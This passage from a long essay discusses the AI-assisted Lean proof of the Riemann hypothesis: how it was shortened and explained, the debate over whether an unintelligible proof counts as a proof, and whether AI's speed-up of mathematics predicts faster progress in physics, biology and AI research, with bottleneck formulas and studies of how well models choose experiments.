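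Rewriting worked far better than deleting. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a new version made with colleagues and Claude. It has a readable edition of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, which is more than 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the next day, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that the compact edition proves exactly the same theorems. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer.

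Jay also estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. He uses the joke figure of 250,000 pages; the same method gives about 310 pages if the figure is 60,000. Both estimates are very rough, because compact code fits more of the argument into each line. For the same reason, the shortest version is not the easiest to learn from.

People also used AI to write explanations. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had a 164-page guide ready on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. McBurnett lists his later 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account that Claude drafted for Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), which divides the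 argument into three parts:

1. Number theory supplies an upper bound for certain sums over primes. The bound is x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes, and it holds throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y.
2. Analysis shows that a zero with real part above 1/2 would break this bound. If ε is 0.001, the bound is x^0.509, whereas a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave of size roughly x^0.6. When x is 10¹⁰⁰, the wave is about a billion times larger than the bound.
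3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs any relevant zero to the left of the critical line with one to the right. Since there are none to the right, there are none to the left either.

By early December mathematicians understood the second and third parts, which use familiar ideas. Naskręcki's atlas also reports separate machine checks of how they follow from the bound. The difficulty is in the first part, which uses the chains of theta lifts described earlier and deep results about the symmetries of equations. Rubinstein's guide reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not prove any of them outright. Adriazola's account also assumes some steps without proof, though it states which ones. The Lean proof guarantees that the bound is true, but readers still cannot learn from these guides why it is true.

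McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying in late November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The shortened proof came out at about the same time, and mathematicians were eager to understand it. On 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

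AI therefore sped up exposition as well as discovery. Alpöge and Claude had needed about six weeks to find the proof, so two weeks after its release it was too early to say that explaining it would take longer. But mathematicians wanted to understand this proof more than any other, and few of the other proofs from 2026 will attract a tenth as much effort.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

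The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede deny that the Lean code is a proof in the full sense. The introduction to *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* says they define a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. They argue that proofs are special because, although mathematicians often take results from other fields on trust, a person can in principle check a proof's reasoning without relying on anyone's word. That requires an argument people can grasp. On the usual view, an ordinary proof is convincing because someone could turn it into a formal one, which makes the formal proof the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

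This objection differs from Tymoczko's complaint that people know the four colour theorem partly from experience. Even someone who accepts the Lean checks as conclusive can ask for insight.

De Toffoli and Duede have arguably changed the meaning of "proof", and mathematicians can rely on the Riemann hypothesis whether or not they call Alpöge's code a proof. But the word matters because jobs and prizes go to people who prove things. The definition also makes a proof depend on its readers, so an argument only three people can follow is a borderline case. Mathematicians already reserve judgement on such arguments, however.

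Tao makes a weaker demand that is easier to apply. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it, and would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) reports that he had already proposed a similar test at a symposium in the spring and added that the speaker should take questions. Questions matter because a person can memorise an AI-written talk without understanding it.

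Insight also has practical uses. Klowden and Tao (2026) note in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that a reader who knows which steps of an argument matter most can judge how far it will generalise, and can often repair a local mistake. A proof assistant removes most of the need for repairs, but its confirmation that a proof is correct does not help anyone generalise it.

### Building on results that nobody has absorbed

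Slow human understanding delays further discoveries only if the discoverers need that understanding. To use a theorem, mathematicians need only its statement, so they can already use the theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, although they do not understand its proof. Reusing a proof's method usually requires more than the statement. Yet McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended Alpöge and Claude's method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. This is the best evidence so far that people using AI can build on an argument before mathematicians in general understand it. But it is a single case, and the new theorem is close to the old one.

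Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, expects such cases to become normal. He assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics, and argues that producing interesting mathematics will then depend less on human understanding, though that understanding can still deepen. He warns that if universities do not adapt, human understanding, and perhaps mathematical progress, could stall.

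Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, made a similar forecast in his prize lecture. Freiberger and Thomas (2026) report in *ICM 2026* that he expects AI to be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. If he is right, AI could take over much of the work that Tao assigns to people. A model might find the natural definitions and the best proof and then teach them to other models.

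Klainerman calls the forecast irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians. He argues that answering existing questions does not show an ability to invent concepts, and gives the example of equations of degree five. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using radicals solves them. Évariste Galois then studied the symmetries of equations' solutions to explain which equations can be solved by radicals. Few people now read Abel's original proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. In October Klainerman saw no sign that AI could do what Galois did.

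The Riemann proof does not settle this disagreement. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. But they do not yet understand the hard part well enough to be sure, and the code could contain a new concept they haven't recognised. Alpöge, whom McBurnett quotes, thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts. Claude helped shorten the proof, which shows that AI can help reorganise a proof, but finding the right concepts would be a bigger step.

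Other mathematicians would regard human understanding as essential even if AI no longer depended on it. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want to replace an "ownership culture", in which people compete to prove theorems first, with one that values understanding, judgement and communication. They suggest that universities base hiring more on talks, discussion and collaborative work and less on papers alone. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that AI cannot decide what matters to people and that mathematicians must make that judgement themselves. Even Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the spring symposium that people might soon outsource thinking but could not outsource understanding.

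If a theorem counts as progress only once people understand it, then human understanding is the slow step almost by definition. Whether it also holds back an engineer who needs a reliable formula, or a company that wants more theorems, is an empirical question. People who disagree about whether mathematics has sped up are often answering different questions.

### Surveys of mathematicians

Two late-2026 surveys of researchers were not designed to measure how well people keep up with new proofs. The advisory group AGMAI asked how companies should release AI-generated results and received about 600 replies from people who chose to write in. In early December, three theoretical computer scientists were still collecting answers to a survey about how FOCS, one of their field's two main conferences, should adapt. The notice introducing Braverman's essay invites people to fill in the FOCS survey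 and describes the present as a "post-superhuman-theorem-prover world", which might discourage those who disagree from answering.

A more useful survey would draw a random sample of mathematicians and ask how many new proofs in their own field they had studied that year, how many they could explain to a colleague, and how both numbers compared with 2024. Asking only whether their backlog of unread proofs had grown would not be enough, because a backlog can grow without understanding slowing down. Suppose a mathematician used to come across 10 relevant proofs a month and study 8, and now comes across 30 and studies 16. The backlog grows by 14 a month instead of 2, even though the mathematician studies twice as many proofs.

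### How far to trust testimony

Without such a survey, most of the evidence about understanding comes from what prominent mathematicians say. Buzzard knows whether he understands a proof, and an editor knows whether more papers are arriving, but mathematicians are much less reliable about what AI will be able to do. In October 2026, according to Zador, Tao said on a podcast that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Five weeks later Alpöge announced the proof. Avigad told audiences in January that AI had not yet had a substantial impact on mathematics, and by November he called that view "ancient history". Both know the field extremely well, so even experts' claims that AI will never digest proofs or invent concepts deserve caution, as do confident forecasts that it soon will.

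Many of the witnesses also have something at stake. Tsimerman was leaving temporarily to work for Google DeepMind when he gave his lecture, and Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says his views predate that work. Mathematicians who stress the value of human understanding are defending their own profession. They may still be right, but their interests are a reason to look for evidence that does not depend on their opinions.

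Some of that evidence will arrive by itself. Wiles and Taylor completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, and before the end of the decade mathematicians published the exposition that Claude later followed. If a similar account of the Riemann proof that justifies every step appears in 2027, and mathematicians who did not write it can teach from it, human understanding of new proofs will have sped up too.

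## Does fast progress in mathematics predict fast progress elsewhere?

Few people outside mathematics need the Riemann hypothesis, but many took its proof as a sign of what AI may soon do in physics, medicine and AI research itself. The argument by analogy runs as follows:

1. Progress in mathematics depends mainly on thinking.
2. AI has greatly sped up mathematics by supplying more and better thinking.
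3. Progress in other fields also depends largely on thinking.
4. So AI will speed up those fields to a similar degree.

Mathematics sometimes needs calculation as well as thought, as the proof of the four colour theorem shows. This partly supports the analogy with other fields, since a field that needs more than thought can still speed up a great deal. But computers calculate faster every year, and AI can write the programs, whereas a cell culture grows about as slowly as it did in 1950.

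One can also doubt that AI has sped up mathematical understanding, which may be the part of mathematics that matters. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, recalls that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, like De Toffoli and Duede, would not count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof. This doubt is a good reason to hesitate before calling mathematics ten times faster, but it matters less for predicting progress in other fields. Medicine, for example, can advance on results that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works.

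The claim about other fields is weaker. The neuroscientist and blogger Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, points out that a lack of mathematical proofs almost never holds biology back. Biologists may still be short of good ideas, however. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The example is fair, but people remember it because the idea worked. Biologists have had many other ideas that looked equally promising and failed in the laboratory, and nobody could have told by thinking alone which ones would work.

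Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if AI is as good at other kinds of thinking as it is at mathematics. Neuroskeptic emphasises that Lean let Claude build safely on each verified lemma, while scientists can never be completely confident in their data. Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction, which Mowshowitz quotes, is similarly limited. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. A reply is that general models, which reason in plain language, have overtaken specialised provers even at writing Lean, so the skill seems fairly general, though all of that evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers.

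### What other fields share with mathematics

Four features make mathematics unusually easy for AI to learn and to do. Other fields share them to different degrees, and the entries here are rough judgements:

| Field | Automatic checking | No measurements needed | Complete written record | Exactly stated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, with proof assistants | Yes | Nearly | Yes |
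| Software | Partly, with tests | Mostly | The code, but often not the reasons for it | Sometimes |
| Theoretical physics | For many calculations | For calculations, but not for choosing a theory | Nearly | For calculations |
| AI research | Partly, with test scores | No physical ones, but long computations | No, since companies keep much of it secret | Sometimes |
| Biology | Rarely | No | No, since much laboratory skill and most failures go unrecorded | Rarely |

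Theoretical physics has already provided a test. In May 2026 Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model came close but got it wrong. He and his colleagues then built a test called TheoPhysEval from 50 unpublished problems collected from other physicists. 凤凰网's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results in September, and that the newly released GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% once the test was complete. When the researchers showed Astra the human solutions to the problems it had apparently got wrong, it found subtle mistakes in several of those solutions. Its corrected score was 49 out of 50.

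So where physics resembles mathematics, AI improved about as quickly. But every problem had a definite answer that a physicist could calculate, and Raju says that anything harder would be an open research question rather than a test. 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) contrasts these calculations with quantum gravity, the attempt to unite quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Observing its effects would take machines far beyond current technology, so an AI model can propose a consistent theory that nobody can test. The same article reports that submissions of high-energy theory papers are up about 30% on the year before, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%, yet AI has not led a major physical discovery. Paper counts are evidently a poor measure of how fast physicists are learning about nature.

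### Thinking against experiment

Amodei, who used to work in biology and neuroscience, did not expect intelligence to remove every limit. He proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a field would achieve if its researchers were smarter, and listed five things that can keep these returns low:

- The outside world has its own speed, so cells, animals and machines take time to respond.
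- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, and even a very intelligent forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and ethical limits slow people down, as in clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He expects intelligence to work around most of these limits over time, for example by finding ways to learn from cells what now requires live animals. In biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

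The bottleneck formula shows what this requires. Suppose researchers in some field spend half their time on experiments and half on thinking. If thinking becomes instantaneous and nothing else changes, the field only doubles its speed. But better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. The essay *You can't skip exploration* divides research output into how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them, and better thinking can improve the last two. If experiments take up a share e of the time, thinking becomes k times faster, and researchers need only one experiment for every m they needed before, the speed-up is

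S = 1 / ((1 − e)/k + e/m).

With e = 0.5, this gives:

| Thinking | Experiments needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | As many as before | 1.8 |
| Instantaneous | As many as before | 2 |
| Instantaneous | Half as many | 4 |
| Instantaneous | A fifth as many | 10 |

Amodei's tenfold acceleration would therefore need a fivefold saving in experiments in such a field, on top of instantaneous thinking.

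Researchers can also gain speed by running more experiments at the same time. Amodei argues that many major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. But he is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year, because some discoveries do depend on earlier ones. Suppose that a century of biology includes a chain of eight discoveries, each of which needs the one before it and takes a year of experiments that can't be shortened. The chain then takes at least eight years, however many laboratories there are.

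Laboratory robots can help choose experiments as well as carry them out. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot that he and his colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. In a 2004 test, its method of choosing experiments cost about a hundredth as much as random choice, but it did only about as well as people. Random choice is a very low standard, and a field speeds up only if machines choose better than its scientists do. King thinks AI is ahead of schedule to automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, but he is not a neutral judge because he has spent decades building such systems.

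William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a conclusion close to Amodei's in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but they start from the amount of research effort. They estimate that each year human research effort grows by about 4%, while the effort AI could supply grows roughly 25-fold. Once the two are equal, the total would grow so fast that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade, even if each further unit of effort achieved much less. One objection, suggested by the formula, is that extra thinkers don't help much once everyone is waiting for experiments. Part of their answer is that AI and robots would eventually expand physical production too, including the equipment experiments need. That would take time, so the acceleration might start slowly in the fields that depend most on equipment.

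Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more concerned with what happens after a discovery. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades. Factory owners, for example, needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

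The mathematical results of 2026 don't provide much evidence against this view. Mathematicians can use a theorem as soon as somebody has verified it, without a factory, a regulator or a customer, so mathematics largely skips the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow. The results are evidence against the expectation that AI's research ability itself would improve slowly. Medicine is an intermediate case. Amodei points out that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months and that people generally use new treatments once they exist. He also thinks ordinary trials are slow in large part because they have to measure the small effects of drugs that barely work.

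### AI research, where experiments are computations

AI research is the closest comparison to mathematics, because its experiments are computations. It also matters more than other fields, because faster AI research would produce better AI, which could speed up everything else. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood quotes on his website, Amodei wrote early in 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its next generation.

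But the computations are often very large. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers who write code several times faster still have to wait for chips, power and clean data. He discusses an evaluation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that the company's rate of progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, and some staff informally reported becoming twelve times as productive. If both figures are right and nothing else changed, the bottleneck formula implies that AI sped up about 55% of the work and left the other 45% as it was. This is only a rough illustration, because people are bad at judging their own productivity and other things did change, including the amount of computing. The public version of METR's report also leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

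Whether scarce computing would stop AI research from accelerating itself depends on how easily thinking can replace computing. Economists often write the output of research as

Y = (½Lʳ + ½Cʳ)^(1/r),

where L is the amount of thinking, C is the amount of computing, and r is larger the more easily one can replace the other. Start with L and C both equal to 1, then increase thinking a hundredfold without adding any computing. If r is −1, this is just the bottleneck formula with p = 0.5, and output rises less than twofold. If r is ½, it rises about 30-fold.

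In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily thinking can replace computing in AI research, using data on four AI companies. They got opposite answers from two reasonable economic models. Thinking replaced computing easily in the simpler one, but hardly at all when they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models. Tom Davidson, who thinks self-sustaining acceleration is quite possible, replies that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. This works if small experiments are a good guide to large AI models, but researchers will gain much less if they have to test each idea at full size.

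OpenAI's own figures show that automation of its research is uneven so far. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If the 46% now took no human time and the rest took as long as before, people would get through the two-to-four-hour tasks about 1.9 times as fast. Checking the agents' work would reduce that gain, but the calculation also leaves out tasks that researchers would never have attempted without agents. OpenAI says that people are still central to AI development.

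### How well models choose experiments

If chips are the scarce resource, it matters a great deal whether AI can learn as much from fewer experiments. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* quotes a warning from the forecasting scenario AI 2027 that, unless they chose better experiments, researchers would "hit sharply diminishing returns" from limited hardware and slow experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this ability directly. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The tested model could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every test, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours. They recruited 24 experts to work on the problems with the same coding agent and limits,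 and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, but this estimate is uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) because results varied enormously between problems. If thinking were instantaneous, a field that spends half its time on experiments would speed up by a factor of 4.6 with this saving, rather than 2 without it. The trend is clearer than the estimate, with the leading models' multiplier doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choices of experiment alone could sustain runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a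 forecast.

The study found slower progress in the quality of the models' final solutions, which has doubled only every 14.6 months, regardless of how much computing they used, with no sign of acceleration. So models are reaching the experts' results much sooner, but their final solutions are improving far more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and it found none with a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either, so this does not show that people are more inventive.

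More thinking about the same experiments helped only a little. Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran. This made its multiplier about 1.4 times as high and cost 53% more, but the interval for that estimate includes no improvement. In real research, the scoring method is often hidden. When the researchers hid it on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half. With only four problems, this could be chance, but one would expect it if AI does best where it can check its own progress, as it can with Lean.

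A model that could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) describes training a model to judge which of two research ideas works better. The researchers included pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea was the worse one, which often misled people but not the model. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the exact scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the errors from guessing that the score would be the same as last time and the smallest errors possible given the randomness of training. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of that gap by about October 2030, which is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months. Until then, researchers will have to run many experiments to learn their results.
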